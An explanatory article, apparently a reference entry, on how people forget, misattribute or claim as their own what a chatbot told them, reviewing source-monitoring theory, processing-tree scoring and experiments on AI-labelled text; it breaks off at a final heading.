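# Source Memory and Chatbots: How People Forget, Mistake or Take Over What an AI Told Them

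## What it means to take a chatbot's statement as one's own

Source memory is a person's memory for where, when or from whom they learned something. Psychologists distinguish it from memory for the thing learned because people often keep one and lose the other. Someone can repeat a fact or a joke for years after forgetting who told it to them. Researchers have studied such losses since the 1950s, mostly with other people, books, pictures and a person's own thoughts as the possible sources. They have only recently begun to study chatbots, which are programs that answer questions in conversational prose.

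AI answers are already a common source of information. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 49% use chatbots and 42% use them to search for information. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so at least one adult in ten reads AI-written answers without using a chatbot.

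### Six outcomes

Suppose a school's business manager asks a chatbot how to cut food waste in the canteen. The chatbot tells her, among other things, that diners without trays take less food and throw less away. Three weeks later, in a budget meeting, she says, "People waste less when you take the trays away." At least six different things could have happened in her mind to produce that sentence.

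She may not remember any source. If a colleague asks how she knows, she honestly answers that she must have picked it up somewhere. Psychologists call it source amnesia when someone remembers a fact but forgets learning it. In an online experiment reported in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the participants whose text came with an AI source label said that no source had been given. This looks similar, but some had presumably forgotten the label and others had never noticed it, and their answers do not show which.

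Or she names the wrong outside source and says, "I read it in an encyclopedia." Errors like this come in degrees. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who reads on ChatGPT's website that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts and later credits Gemini, a rival chatbot. That person may still know that the statement came from an AI, which is probably more useful than knowing which website it came from. A person who credits Wikipedia is wrong about both.

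The manager might instead present removing the trays as her own idea. If she sincerely believes it was, this is unconscious plagiarism. She no longer thinks anybody told her, so it will not occur to her to check what she was told. If she knows the chatbot proposed the idea and takes the credit anyway, it is not unconscious plagiarism, because she remembers the source correctly.

Suppose, too, that she had visited the canteen before she asked, and that the chatbot's answer mentioned half-full plates left on trays. In the meeting she describes the half-full plates she saw there, although there were none. A detail she only read about has entered her memory of something she witnessed, a distortion psychologists call the misinformation effect. It can happen even when the general claim, here the one about trays, is true. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* gives the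 courtroom example of a witness who has to decide whether she saw the defendant with a knife or just heard about the knife later.

Her belief may also have changed. Perhaps she doubted the claim when she read it because she knew that chatbots make things up, but three weeks later she remembers the claim and no longer doubts it. Researchers use the term "sleeper effect" for a message that people first discount but that influences them more over time. To show that this happened to her, someone would need to know what she believed on both occasions, and the meeting shows only her later belief.

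Finally, she may remember that a chatbot made the claim, say so if asked, and believe it. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, gave 103 participants 30 ready-made answers to judge, some labeled "ChatGPT" and some labeled "computer". Participants accepted 68.0% of the answers labeled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labeled "computer". The gap is small, and both labels refer to a machine. But participants could see the label as they judged each answer, so forgetting the source cannot explain the difference. A rise in belief after a chat with an AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone has mixed up their sources.

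Several of these things can happen together. The manager might lose her doubt about the claim because she has forgotten the source that made her doubt it. They still need separate names because they call for different remedies. Reminding the manager that the claim came from a chatbot would correct her if she thinks she read it in an encyclopedia, but she would learn nothing new if she already remembers the source.

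### Item memory and source memory

Item memory is remembering that one has encountered a statement, idea or event before. If the manager recognizes the sentence about trays in a list, she has item memory for it. If she also remembers that it came from the chatbot, she has source memory too. She can have both kinds of memory without believing the sentence.

A person can remember an item without remembering its source. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, review studies in which younger and older adults often differ in source memory even when their item memory is equal. People with damage to the frontal lobes consistently have trouble remembering sources but little or no trouble recognizing items. The pattern varies with the kind of source and how people study the material, so it doesn't support a general claim that older people forget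 sources.

*Slowly learned but not forgotten* describes an extreme case, CJ, a man with amnesia since childhood. Researchers taught him new abbreviations, and he retained knowledge of them over long follow-ups. When they asked where he had learned one, he tended to give a plausible occasion, but he might give a different one at the next session. His answers sounded just like those he gave about abbreviations he had known before the training. CJ's condition is rare, but healthy people also have to work out where their knowledge came from because, as Johnson and Mitchell explain, a memory typically carries no label naming its source.

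### The source test

Researchers measure the two kinds of memory with a source test. Participants first study items from two or more sources. After a delay of minutes or days, the experimenter mixes these items with new ones and presents them one at a time. Participants say whether each item is old or new and, if they call it old, which source it came from. In *Memory and metamemory for social interactions*, for example, participants had seen 64 items in either a kitchen or a bathroom, and the test mixed these with 32 new ones. Without new items, a participant who called everything old would appear to remember every item.

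Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, adapted the procedure to chatbots. Their 184 participants each thought up 40 short solutions to practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each solution. At both stages they alternated between working alone and working with a chatbot. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said whether they remembered working on each one. If they did, they also said whether they had worked alone or with AI support, first for the idea and then for the text. At the start of this second session, only 18 participants guessed that it would be about remembering their earlier work. This makes the test more lifelike, since people who use a chatbot at work do not normally rehearse who wrote what.

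The sources offered as answers determine which errors a source memory test can detect. To detect when people credit a chatbot's statement to an encyclopedia, the experimenter has to offer "chatbot" and "encyclopedia" as answers. Detecting unconscious plagiarism requires "chatbot" and "myself", and detecting when people think they saw something they only read about requires "saw it" and "read about it". Source amnesia is harder to detect because participants who don't remember the source, but must pick one of two, will guess. Source tests don't measure changes in belief, so researchers have to measure those with separate ratings.

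### Why correct answers mislead

The obvious score, the share of source questions that a participant gets right, is a poor measure of memory because someone guessing between two sources will be right about half the time. The report on CJ makes this point about his two-choice tests, and it treats even his correct answers as unlikely to reflect real recollection.

Healthy participants guess too. In an experiment in *Adaptive memory*, participants first judged how relevant words were either to survival or to moving abroad. In a later test, they attributed about 15% to 17% of new words to one of these two tasks. Those words had appeared in neither task, so participants could not have been remembering a source.

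People also don't guess evenly. Someone who says "chatbot" whenever in doubt will do well on the chatbot's statements and badly on the others. Researchers often try to avoid this problem by scoring only the items that a participant recognized, but *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* lists this score among the measures that mix memory with guessing.

The choice of score can change a study's conclusion. Cooper and colleagues asked 18 younger and 18 older adults whether an object had kept its place on a background scene or switched sides. By the standard score, the older adults had worse item memory. That difference disappeared once the researchers separated memory from guessing, but the older adults were still more ready to call things old. In a second experiment, with different participants, only the more careful analysis showed an effect of age on memory.

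### The simplest processing tree

Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, proposed separating memory from guessing with multinomial processing trees. These statistical models list the mental steps that could lead to each answer and give each step a probability. The simplest version for two sources needs three probabilities. In the example used here, source A is the chatbot, source B is an encyclopedia, and the item came from A.

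The participant recognizes the item with probability *d*. If she does not recognize it, she answers "new". If she does, she remembers its source with probability *s* and answers "A". If she recognizes it but cannot remember the source, she guesses A with probability *g* and B with probability 1 − *g*.

Two paths therefore end in the answer "A". One runs through recognition and real source memory, and its probability is *d* × *s*. The other runs through recognition, a failure of source memory and a lucky guess, with probability *d* × (1 − *s*) × *g*. Adding the two gives

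P(answer A | item from A) = *ds* + *d*(1 − *s*)*g* = *d*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*]

where the vertical bar means "given". For an item from B, the answer "A" can only be a wrong guess, so its probability is *d*(1 − *s*)*g*.

As a made-up example, suppose that *d* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.6, and that the participant studies 100 statements from each source. She recognizes 80 of the chatbot's statements and remembers that 40 of them came from the chatbot. She guesses on the other 40, saying "chatbot" 24 times and "encyclopedia" 16 times. That makes 64 correct answers out of 100, which matches the formula: 0.8 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6] = 0.64. She attributes 80% of the chatbot statements she recognized to the right source, but remembers the source of only half of them.

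A different participant might remember no sources (*s* = 0) and guess "chatbot" 80% of the time. He also gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two participants have the same result on the chatbot's statements, so we need their results on the encyclopedia's statements to tell them apart.

| Participant | Statements from | Answers "chatbot" | Answers "encyclopedia" | Answers "new" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers half the sources | Chatbot | 64 | 16 | 20 |
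| Remembers no sources | Chatbot | 64 | 16 | 20 |
| Remembers half the sources | Encyclopedia | 24 | 56 | 20 |
| Remembers no sources | Encyclopedia | 64 | 16 | 20 |

A researcher can use the same comparison to estimate memory from answers. Among the items she recognized, the woman says "chatbot" to 80% of the chatbot's statements and to 30% of the encyclopedia's (24 of 80). Guessing raises both rates by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect and leaves *s*, which is 0.5. For the man the difference is zero. This method assumes that *s* is the same for both sources. Correct answers alone can be misleading. The woman has 64 for the chatbot and 56 for the encyclopedia, which suggests that she remembers the chatbot better, but she remembers both equally well.

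Researchers normally add at least one more probability, *b*, which is the probability that a participant who fails to recognize an item guesses that it is old. Heck, Arnold and Arnold (2017) give the resulting formula in *TreeBUGS*, with a third term for people who guess "old" and then also guess the source. In the example, with *b* = 0.15 and the same *g*, this term would add 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.018, or about two correct answers in a hundred. Their full tree also lets memory differ from source to source, so it has eight unknown probabilities but only six independent response frequencies to estimate them from. Researchers therefore have to set some of the probabilities equal on theoretical grounds.

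These assumptions can be disputed. The tree treats remembering as all or nothing, while rival models from signal-detection theory treat it as a matter of degree. Cooper and colleagues also order the tree differently, so that a person either retrieves the item together with its source or, failing that, may still recognize the item alone. In a basic two-source test, both trees fit the answers equally well but give different figures for item memory. In the made-up example, item memory is 0.8 in the usual tree. In the reordered tree it is about 0.67, because the woman recognizes 40 of the 60 chatbot statements whose source she does not retrieve.

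The estimates are also averages over a whole set of items, so a value of *s* can't show whether the manager remembers where she got her sentence about trays. Zindulka and colleagues found that their trees reproduced participants' average answers well but missed some of the dependence between individual answers. They link this to differences between the sentences, some of which reveal their origin more clearly through style or content.

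## How people work out where a memory came from

A processing tree estimates how often people remember a source, but it doesn't show how they do it. The usual explanation goes back to 1981, when the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a model of reality monitoring, the process people use to tell things they perceived apart from things they only thought or imagined. Johnson recalls the puzzle behind the model in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*. People use general knowledge to understand what they hear, so they risk remembering things nobody said, and she wondered what keeps their memories from becoming complete fabrications.

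Johnson and Raye proposed that memories of perceptions and memories of thoughts differ on average. A memory of something seen or heard usually has more sensory detail and more detail about place and time. A memory of one's own thought usually has more traces of mental work, such as searching for a word or reasoning something out, which Johnson and Raye called cognitive operations. People judge where a memory came from by weighing these features or by comparing the memory with others of the same kind. Because the differences are only averages, people can mistake a vivid daydream for a real event, or a remark they barely noticed for their own thought.

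In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the model to every kind of source. Their theory, the source monitoring framework, covers how a person works out which of two newspapers she read something in, or whether she said something or only thought it. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the cues involved: context, sensory qualities such as color or pitch, meaning, feeling, and cognitive operations. If someone remembers how a news story sounded but has no picture of it, she will probably conclude that she heard it on the radio.

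The term "source tag" can mislead, because memories carry no labels. Psychologists who use the term often mean a label on a page or screen, which a reader may or may not notice and later recall, like any other detail. Marking a chatbot's answer as AI-written therefore doesn't attach the mark to the reader's memory of the answer.

### Quick and deliberate judgments

People usually judge where a memory came from quickly, by whether it seems like something they read or something they thought of. They can also reason about it from other things they know. Garrison and colleagues give the example of a train ticket that makes someone more confident that a remembered trip took place. The business manager from the canteen example might reason that she has never looked up canteens in an encyclopedia, so the sentence about trays must have come from somewhere else.

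In the 1993 framework, people reason more when the quick impression is unclear or conflicts with something they know, and when a mistake would have consequences for them. A witness in court has more reason to check her memory than someone telling a story at dinner. Reasoning also takes time and attention, so people who are hurried or distracted tend to stay with the quick impression. Garrison and colleagues still consider the relation between the two forms of judgment an open question.

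In *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, Johnson, Kounios and Reeder found that even quick judgments of source take longer than recognition. They also found that accuracy about the source developed sooner for imagined items than for perceived ones, which fits the idea that different kinds of detail come back at different speeds. Someone who answers at once may recognize a statement without yet knowing where she met it.

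Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that people retrieve a memory and then evaluate it. *Remember the source* reports that regions of the parietal lobe, toward the back of the head, were more active when participants named the right source, while frontal regions were most active when they made errors. The paper interprets this as a sign that the parietal regions signal a successful retrieval and the frontal ones monitor the result. King and Miller (2014) found more activity in parts of both lobes when participants judged perceived events than when they judged imagined ones. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, pooled nine studies with 172 healthy people in total and found that the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and part of the cerebellum were involved. Few regions remained significant after the strictest statistical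 correction, probably because there were so few studies.

### Oneself or someone else

If thoughts and perceptions leave different traces, people should find it easier to tell their own words from another person's than to tell apart the words of two other people. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, tested this in small groups of college students, where two students took turns saying single words while the others listened. Later, the speakers were better than the listeners at identifying who had said each word. This held whether the speakers had a good deal of freedom in what they said or were limited by specific cues.

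Speakers had more to do than listeners, so they may have paid more attention. Bornstein and LeCompte (1995), in *A comparison of item and source forgetting*, avoided this problem by giving the same 66 students both kinds of question. The students heard some words, read others and completed the rest from fragments, such as "b_u_" for a color. Later they were asked whether they had heard or read some of the words, and whether they had completed others themselves. They were better at recognizing their own completions than at telling heard words from read ones, although both abilities declined over 48 hours. However, the students had spent more time and effort on the fragments, which may explain part of the advantage.

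How easily people recognize their own contribution also depends on what it resembles. In a study by Garrison and colleagues, 45 participants saw or heard well-known word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes they received the whole pair, and sometimes they received only the first word and had to supply the second. They then spoke the complete pair aloud or said it silently to themselves. Minutes later, they had to say whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it or not met the pair at all.

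Participants judged the source more accurately for pairs they had spoken. They had also spoken the pairs they received whole, so having said a word aloud did not by itself show where it came from. Garrison and colleagues tentatively suggest that saying a word one has just come up with takes more planning than repeating one. Hearing the material rather than seeing it made participants worse at recognizing the words they had supplied, but made no reliable difference for the words they had received. Words people say silently to themselves are more like heard speech than print.

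Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, varied how closely the imagined words resembled the heard ones. Their 24 students heard an assistant say some words and imagined others. One group imagined the words in their own voices, another in a third person's voice, and another in the assistant's voice. Of the words they recognized, the three groups correctly sorted 89%, 78% and 62%, respectively, into heard and imagined. The groups had only seven to nine members each, but the gap between imagining in one's own voice and in the assistant's is large.

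### "It had to be you"

The students in that experiment mistook imagined words for heard ones more often than the reverse. They said they had heard 12% of the words they had imagined in their own voices and 44% of those they had imagined in the assistant's voice. Depending on the group, they called only 7% to 12% of the heard words imagined. In *Reality monitoring*, Johnson, Raye and Durso (1980) asked participants to listen to the last word of some sentences and silently fill in the last word of others. These participants also seldom mistook a heard word for their own thought. They were less likely to attribute a word to an outside source when they had filled it in twice.

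Johnson and Raye called one cause of this pattern the "it had to be you" effect. People expect to remember coming up with something, so when an item seems familiar but they don't remember any mental work of their own, they conclude that it came from somebody else. The effect is easiest to see with new words. The students who had imagined words in their own voices claimed to have heard 15% of the new words and to have imagined only 2%.

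The effect also occurs with words people say aloud. In *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, participants were more likely to credit the experimenter with word pairs they had spoken themselves than to claim the experimenter's pairs as their own. This was equally true of people prone to hearing voices and of the comparison group. Garrison and colleagues found errors in the same direction whether participants had seen or heard the pairs, and whether they had spoken them or only thought them.

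But people don't always credit weak memories to others. Hoffman (1997), in *Role of memory strength in reality monitoring decisions*, found the usual bias with words, which participants remembered better if they had imagined them. They remembered pictures better if they had seen them, and when they wrongly recognized a new picture, they tended to say they had imagined it. Hoffman concluded that people credit a faint memory to whichever source usually leaves fainter ones. When he changed the relative strength of imagined and seen memories, the bias changed as he had predicted. Bink and colleagues (1999), in *An alternative conceptualization to memory "strength" in reality monitoring*, explained his results differently, so the reason for the reversal is disputed.

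A second experiment by Johnson, Foley and Leach also gives reason for caution. Its 15 participants heard the assistant only on tape. They said they had imagined 19% of the words they had heard, and they attributed new words to their imagination slightly more often than to the assistant (10% against 7%). They had imagined twice as many words as they had heard, which may have made "imagined" the more natural guess. The speaker's absence may also have mattered, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

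### Guessing from what is plausible

When people can't remember the source, they often choose one that fits the content. This source guessing works fairly well in daily life, because a left-wing newspaper does print more left-wing opinions. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, designed an experiment in which this strategy could not work. They showed 122 students 80 statements about invented brands, half under the label "Advertisement" and half under the name of a fictitious institute for product testing. Only half of the statements sounded believable, and the researchers assigned the labels so that believability gave no clue to the source.

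The students rated how credible each statement was based on its content and source, so they had a reason to notice the label. They then memorized digits for about ten minutes before a surprise test, in which they saw the statements again without labels, mixed with new ones. Bell and colleagues used a processing tree model to separate memory from guessing. For statements that the students recognized, the estimated probability of also remembering the label ranged from 0.02 to 0.37, depending on the label and on how believable the statement was. A second experiment with 111 students, in which a third of the statements had no label, gave estimates from 0.00 to 0.24.

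In both experiments the students were more likely to guess "advertisement" for the unbelievable statements. They may have guessed partly from subject matter. One of the believable statements said that glucose tablets had done well in a standardized comparative test, the kind of result a testing institute would publish. Distrust did not make the label more memorable either. For unbelievable statements in the first experiment, the students remembered the institute's label far better than the advertising label. The very low figures may be specific to this task, since the sources of many brand claims under two alternating labels are harder to keep track of than the source of one conversation about a canteen.

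### What a chatbot's answer leaves in memory

A typed chatbot answer offers fewer of these cues than a conversation with a colleague. The discussion below applies the framework to an ordinary chat and is so far inference.

A chatbot's answers all appear in the same window and typeface, and in roughly the same place. People use such details to work out where a memory came from. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, describe an experiment in which participants saw words in large or small type in the upper or lower part of a screen. Those who remembered a word's size also remembered its position better. The chat window may therefore help the manager distinguish a chatbot's answer from a printed leaflet, but it will not help her distinguish Tuesday's answer from Friday's, or one chatbot from another with a similar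 layout. An AI summary on a search page is even harder to distinguish from other sources, because it shares the page with links to them.

A typed answer also has no voice or face. Johnson, Foley and Leach suspected that people are especially likely to confuse what someone said with what they imagined that person saying when they communicate by letter or telephone, because there is so little to see or hear. A typed chat resembles an exchange of letters, except that the user has no memory of the correspondent's voice. Many chatbots can also speak. If Garrison and colleagues' results carry over, users who listen to a chatbot should mistake their own silent thoughts for something it said more often than users who read its answers.

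The surroundings may not help much either, because the manager probably uses the chatbot at the same desk where she reads reports and email. If it answers everything in the same even tone, she will also have little emotion to remember, unless the answer itself alarms or amuses her.

The meaning of a statement is a weak cue to whether it came from a chatbot, because chatbots answer questions on almost any subject. A reader can often guess which newspaper printed an opinion, but a sentence about trays and food waste could have come from a chatbot, an encyclopedia or a trade magazine. Some chatbot answers have a recognizable style, which may help if the reader remembers the wording and not just the gist.

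Mental effort is the cue that varies most. Reading a fluent answer takes less effort than composing a question. In a chat, people alternate between the two while staying on the same subject. The manager might type that the trays seem too large and get back a paragraph that recommends removing them. In the three studies in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people more often claimed to have perceived an imagined object when it looked like, or was related in meaning to, something they had perceived. By the same logic, the manager may later think that the chatbot was first to mention the size of the trays.

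### Predictions for people who use chatbots

The framework and these experiments lead to seven predictions.

1. People should often confuse a chatbot with other sources of text, and most often with other chatbots.
2. People should seldom mistake a statement they merely read in a chat for their own idea.
3. People should tend to credit faint memories to an outside source. Someone who only dimly remembers a suggestion she made in a chat should tend to think that the chatbot made it.
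4. The more work people put into a chatbot's idea, for example by adapting or rewriting it, the more often they should take it for their own.
5. People who can't remember the source should guess from their opinion of chatbots. Those who think chatbots unreliable should blame them for odd claims that came from elsewhere, and credit their sound claims to better-regarded sources.
6. People should more often credit a chatbot with their own unspoken thoughts after listening to it than after reading its answers.
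7. People should make fewer mistakes when they have the time and a reason to think about where a statement came from.

Some of these predictions conflict. The manager may at first just read the sentence about trays, then work out the savings for her own canteen and put the proposal on a slide. Her memory of the idea now includes much of her own mental work, so the fourth prediction applies instead of the second. The framework doesn't specify how much work this takes. It would be consistent with an experiment that found almost no unconscious plagiarism when people only read answers, and with another that found a lot when people wrote with a chatbot.

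Which way people are likely to err also depends on whether they remember their own contributions or the chatbot's better. If the manager thinks hard about her questions and skims the answers, her own ideas should leave the stronger memories, and she should credit faint memories to the chatbot. If she types a few words quickly and studies a long answer, Hoffman's account implies that she should credit faint memories to herself. Her opinion of chatbots can also affect her guesses. When she faintly remembers a clever idea, the "it had to be you" effect would lead her to credit the chatbot, but if she thinks little of chatbots, that opinion would lead her to credit herself. The framework doesn't predict which would prevail.

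"Seldom" in the second prediction refers to the share of statements that people misjudge. Someone who reads thousands of chatbot statements a year could wrongly claim dozens of them as her own even if she was right about 99 in every 100. The low error rates also come from tests in which an experimenter asked about the source of every item that participants recognized. In a budget meeting, the manager may never consider where her idea came from, because there may be nobody who asks.

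## Remembering a fact and forgetting who said it

If a colleague asks the manager where she got her claim about the trays, she may find that she doesn't know. This is source amnesia rather than ordinary forgetting, because she still remembers the claim. Source amnesia is harder to tell apart from naming the wrong source, because people who have forgotten how they learned something may still name a source when asked.

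Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, distinguished source forgetting from source amnesia by whether the person still remembers the occasion. Suppose one of two lecturers told a student something. If she remembers that it was one of them but picks the wrong one, she shows source forgetting. If she says that she guessed it or read it in a newspaper, she has forgotten the lecture altogether and shows source amnesia. By this rule, a manager who credits Gemini with something ChatGPT wrote doesn't have source amnesia, as long as she remembers asking a chatbot. A manager who credits an encyclopedia may well have it, and may be naming the encyclopedia only because it is a plausible source.

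### Patients who learned invented facts

Psychologists had described source amnesia in patients since at least 1911, when Édouard Claparède read a story to a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder linked to alcohol. Minutes later she could recall some of the details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and thought the details had come into her head by chance. Cases like hers don't show whether healthy people with equally weak memories would do the same. The patients also had only one possible source, so they could not mistake one source for another. In earlier experiments, healthy participants had to choose between the experimenters' sources, so they could not answer that they had read something in a newspaper.

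Schacter and colleagues designed a test that allowed both errors. Two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table and taught eight patients with severe memory disorders 32 invented facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. The patients could not have learned these facts anywhere else. The experimenters also asked about well-known facts, such as what Al Capone did, so that "school" or "television" was sometimes a sensible answer when they asked how a patient knew something. They repeated each question about an invented fact after one or four other questions.

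Even at these short delays, the patients recalled only about 30% of the invented facts. For 39% of the facts they recalled, they did not remember that either experimenter had told them. They usually said they had guessed or worked out the answer, but in three out of ten such cases they made up a source. One woman correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats and said she had read it in a newspaper.

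To find out whether weak memory alone could explain this, the researchers taught 24 students 54 such facts. They tested half the students after 20 minutes and half after a week. The students who waited a week recalled 31% of the facts, about as many as the patients did. The table shows whom each group credited with the facts they recalled.

| Group | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Neither experimenter |
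|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, after one or four questions | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, after 20 minutes | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, after a week | 58% | 36% | 6% |

After a week the students often confused the two experimenters, but they nearly always knew that one of them had supplied the fact. Weak memory alone therefore doesn't explain the patients' source amnesia. Patients who did worse on tasks sensitive to frontal lobe damage had more source amnesia. Four other people who had trouble with one of these tasks, but no severe memory disorder, had none. Source amnesia may require both problems, but these groups are too small to settle it.

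The students had more help remembering their sources than people usually get, because both experimenters sat in the room during the test and the students had to name a source for every answer. Schacter and colleagues also accept that healthy people might show as much source amnesia as the patients after months or years. Few people, for example, remember who first told them that George Washington was the first US president. The manager makes her claim three weeks after the chat, without the chatbot in front of her, so 6% is probably too low an estimate for someone in her position.

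### Older adults

Schacter, Osowiecki and colleagues (1994) examined in *Source Memory* whether older people have particular trouble remembering sources or just remember less of everything. They showed photographs of 32 people to 32 older adults, whose average age was 68, and 32 younger adults. Each photograph came with a recording of that person stating an invented fact about a celebrity. Half of each age group rated how believable the fact was. The other half rated how likable the speaker seemed, which directed their attention to the source. Ten minutes later, the participants answered questions about the facts and described who had stated each one.

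Among those who rated believability, the older adults recalled 90% of the facts and the younger adults 93%. But the older adults correctly gave the speaker's sex, race and age for only 15% of the facts, hardly better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, while the younger adults did so for 47%. Among those who rated likability, the older adults recalled fewer facts, so the researchers gave another 16 older adults an extra viewing. They recalled as many facts as the younger adults (64% against 62%) but still described fewer speakers correctly (24% against 39%), so looking closely at the speaker did not remove the difference.

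Participants had to describe a speaker for every fact, so these figures show poor memory for who said something, not source amnesia in the strict sense. Schacter and colleagues also review exceptions, including an earlier experiment in which older adults were disproportionately bad at remembering sources when each of two speakers presented several facts in a row, but not when the speakers alternated. A long chatbot answer is also a series of statements from one source. If the finding carries over, older users may have more trouble remembering the source of statements in such an answer than in a conversation among several people.

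### Facts people think they already knew

Healthy people of any age can make a different mistake within a single session. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had participants read short stories containing true and false statements about the real world, then take a general knowledge test soon afterwards. Participants gave an answer, true or false, more often if they had read it in a story. Rereading the stories increased the effect.

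The participants knew they were using the stories, but reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the stories, so most participants can't have believed them beforehand.

This illusion of prior knowledge differs from source amnesia because a reader can remember the story perfectly well and still think it repeated something she already knew. With this illusion, the manager would think the chatbot had confirmed what she had learned elsewhere, although it was her only source. If a colleague asked whether a chatbot had told her about the trays, she would correctly say yes, but she would still overestimate how much support the claim has.

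The apparent size of the illusion depends on how researchers ask about it. In *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect*, Begg, Robertson and colleagues (1996) ran six experiments with nearly 1,000 people, who studied factual statements and then took a general knowledge test. Participants told to write only the answers they would have known without studying wrote about 20% too many, while those told to write only the answers they had just learned wrote about the right number.

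The first result alone would suggest that people mistake new knowledge for old, and the second that they distinguish the two very well. Begg and colleagues think both explanations are partly true. People partly know which answers are new, but being asked what they already knew distracts them from this. They can also find ways to pick out recent answers without really remembering the source. This suggests that "Did the chatbot tell you that?" is a better question for a chatbot user than "Did you know that already?"

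People can remember a source and still absorb its errors. In Fazio and Marsh's *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories* (2008), children listened to stories with correct and incorrect facts. Only the older children later gave the stories' errors as answers to general knowledge questions, although they remembered the source better than the younger ones. Already knowing the correct answer also offers little protection. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people picked up errors from fiction even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence. The effect was equally large whether or not they had known the fact.

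In a related experiment, readers said whether they remembered learning each answer or just knew it. Over two days, information from the stories shifted from "remembered" to "just known", and the shift was greater for correct information than for misleading information. Repeated testing reduced the shift. People who say they just know something may still remember its source, but they no longer seem to relive the moment of reading it, which is one thing that could remind them where it came from.

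### Statements from AI and human websites

People who learn a fact from a chatbot may never form much memory of its source. Metzger and colleagues investigated whether people spontaneously register that an AI wrote what they are reading. They recruited 101 German speakers aged 18 to 50 online and asked them to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. The participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. The researchers chose statements that most people would be unsure about and assigned them to the sites at random, so the content gave no clue to the source.

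After another task, the researchers gave participants a surprise test that mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones. For each statement, participants said either that it was new or which of the six websites had shown it. This procedure adapts the "Who Said What?" method, which social psychologists introduced in 1978 and have used to study whether people automatically sort speakers by gender or age.

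The method relies on the pattern of errors. Someone may forget that a statement came from ChatGPT but remember that an AI wrote it. She will then choose among the three AI sites, and if she is wrong, she will have picked one of the other two. If she remembers nothing about the source, she will pick a human site in some of her mistakes. The better people remember the category, the larger the share of their errors that are sites in the same category.

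Counting errors would again mix memory with guessing, so Metzger and colleagues used a processing tree with an additional step. A participant who recognizes a statement but doesn't remember the website may still remember whether it was an AI site or a human one. If she has forgotten that too, she guesses. The model gave these probabilities:

| Step in the model | AI websites | Human websites |
|---|---|---|
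| Recognizing the statement | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Remembering the exact website | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Remembering the category after forgetting the website | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The model uses a single recognition estimate for both kinds of site. Participants recognized the statements well but remembered almost nothing about where they came from. The estimate of source memory did not differ reliably from zero for AI sites, and was small but reliably above zero for human sites. When participants guessed the category, they chose AI about half the time. These estimates imply that participants attributed about 51% of the AI statements they recognized to an AI site, which is about chance, and about 57% of the human statements they recognized to a human site.

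The standard errors of the two category estimates are 0.06 and 0.05, so the difference between them could be due to chance. It isn't enough to conclude that people remember AI sources worse than human ones.

Metzger and colleagues also caution that participants may not have paid attention to the sources at all, since they barely remembered the individual websites either. The cover story gave them a reason to learn the answers for the quiz, but not to remember where they had found them. If they ignored the sources, the result is weak evidence about AI in particular. The researchers plan a follow-up with a US sample and more conspicuous sources.

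The participants also looked at screenshots that someone else had chosen. The manager decided to open a chatbot and typed the question herself, which gives her more to remember. The experiment is closer to coming across AI text without asking for it, as people do with the summaries above search results.

### Labels that readers don't remember

In that experiment, participants had to keep track of 84 statements and six websites. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, each of 774 German adults read a single short text on nutrition. ChatGPT had written all the texts, but only 383 participants saw a note saying so directly below the text. Participants rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message telling a friend about it. Then the researchers asked them whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

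The 58.5% who said no are the people mentioned at the start of this reference. The other 159 said yes, but only 135 of them, or 35% of everyone shown the note, then named ChatGPT or an AI. These 135 were probably not guessing, because nobody in the group without the note named an AI. People with more education or more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to name an AI.

Participants had only one text to remember and answered in the same session in which they read it, so many had probably never noticed the note. To find out how many forgot it, researchers would have to question some readers immediately and others after a delay. Some participants may also have paid little attention to the whole survey, although all of them passed two attention checks.

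The messages to friends also suggest how easily the source is lost. Of the 569 people who wrote one, only 17 mentioned AI. Many of them had never seen the note, so the proportion was higher among those who had, perhaps 6% if they wrote about half of the messages. Still, a friend who receives one of the other messages never learns that the information came from an AI, which is different from forgetting it.

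### Mistaking what one can look up for what one knows

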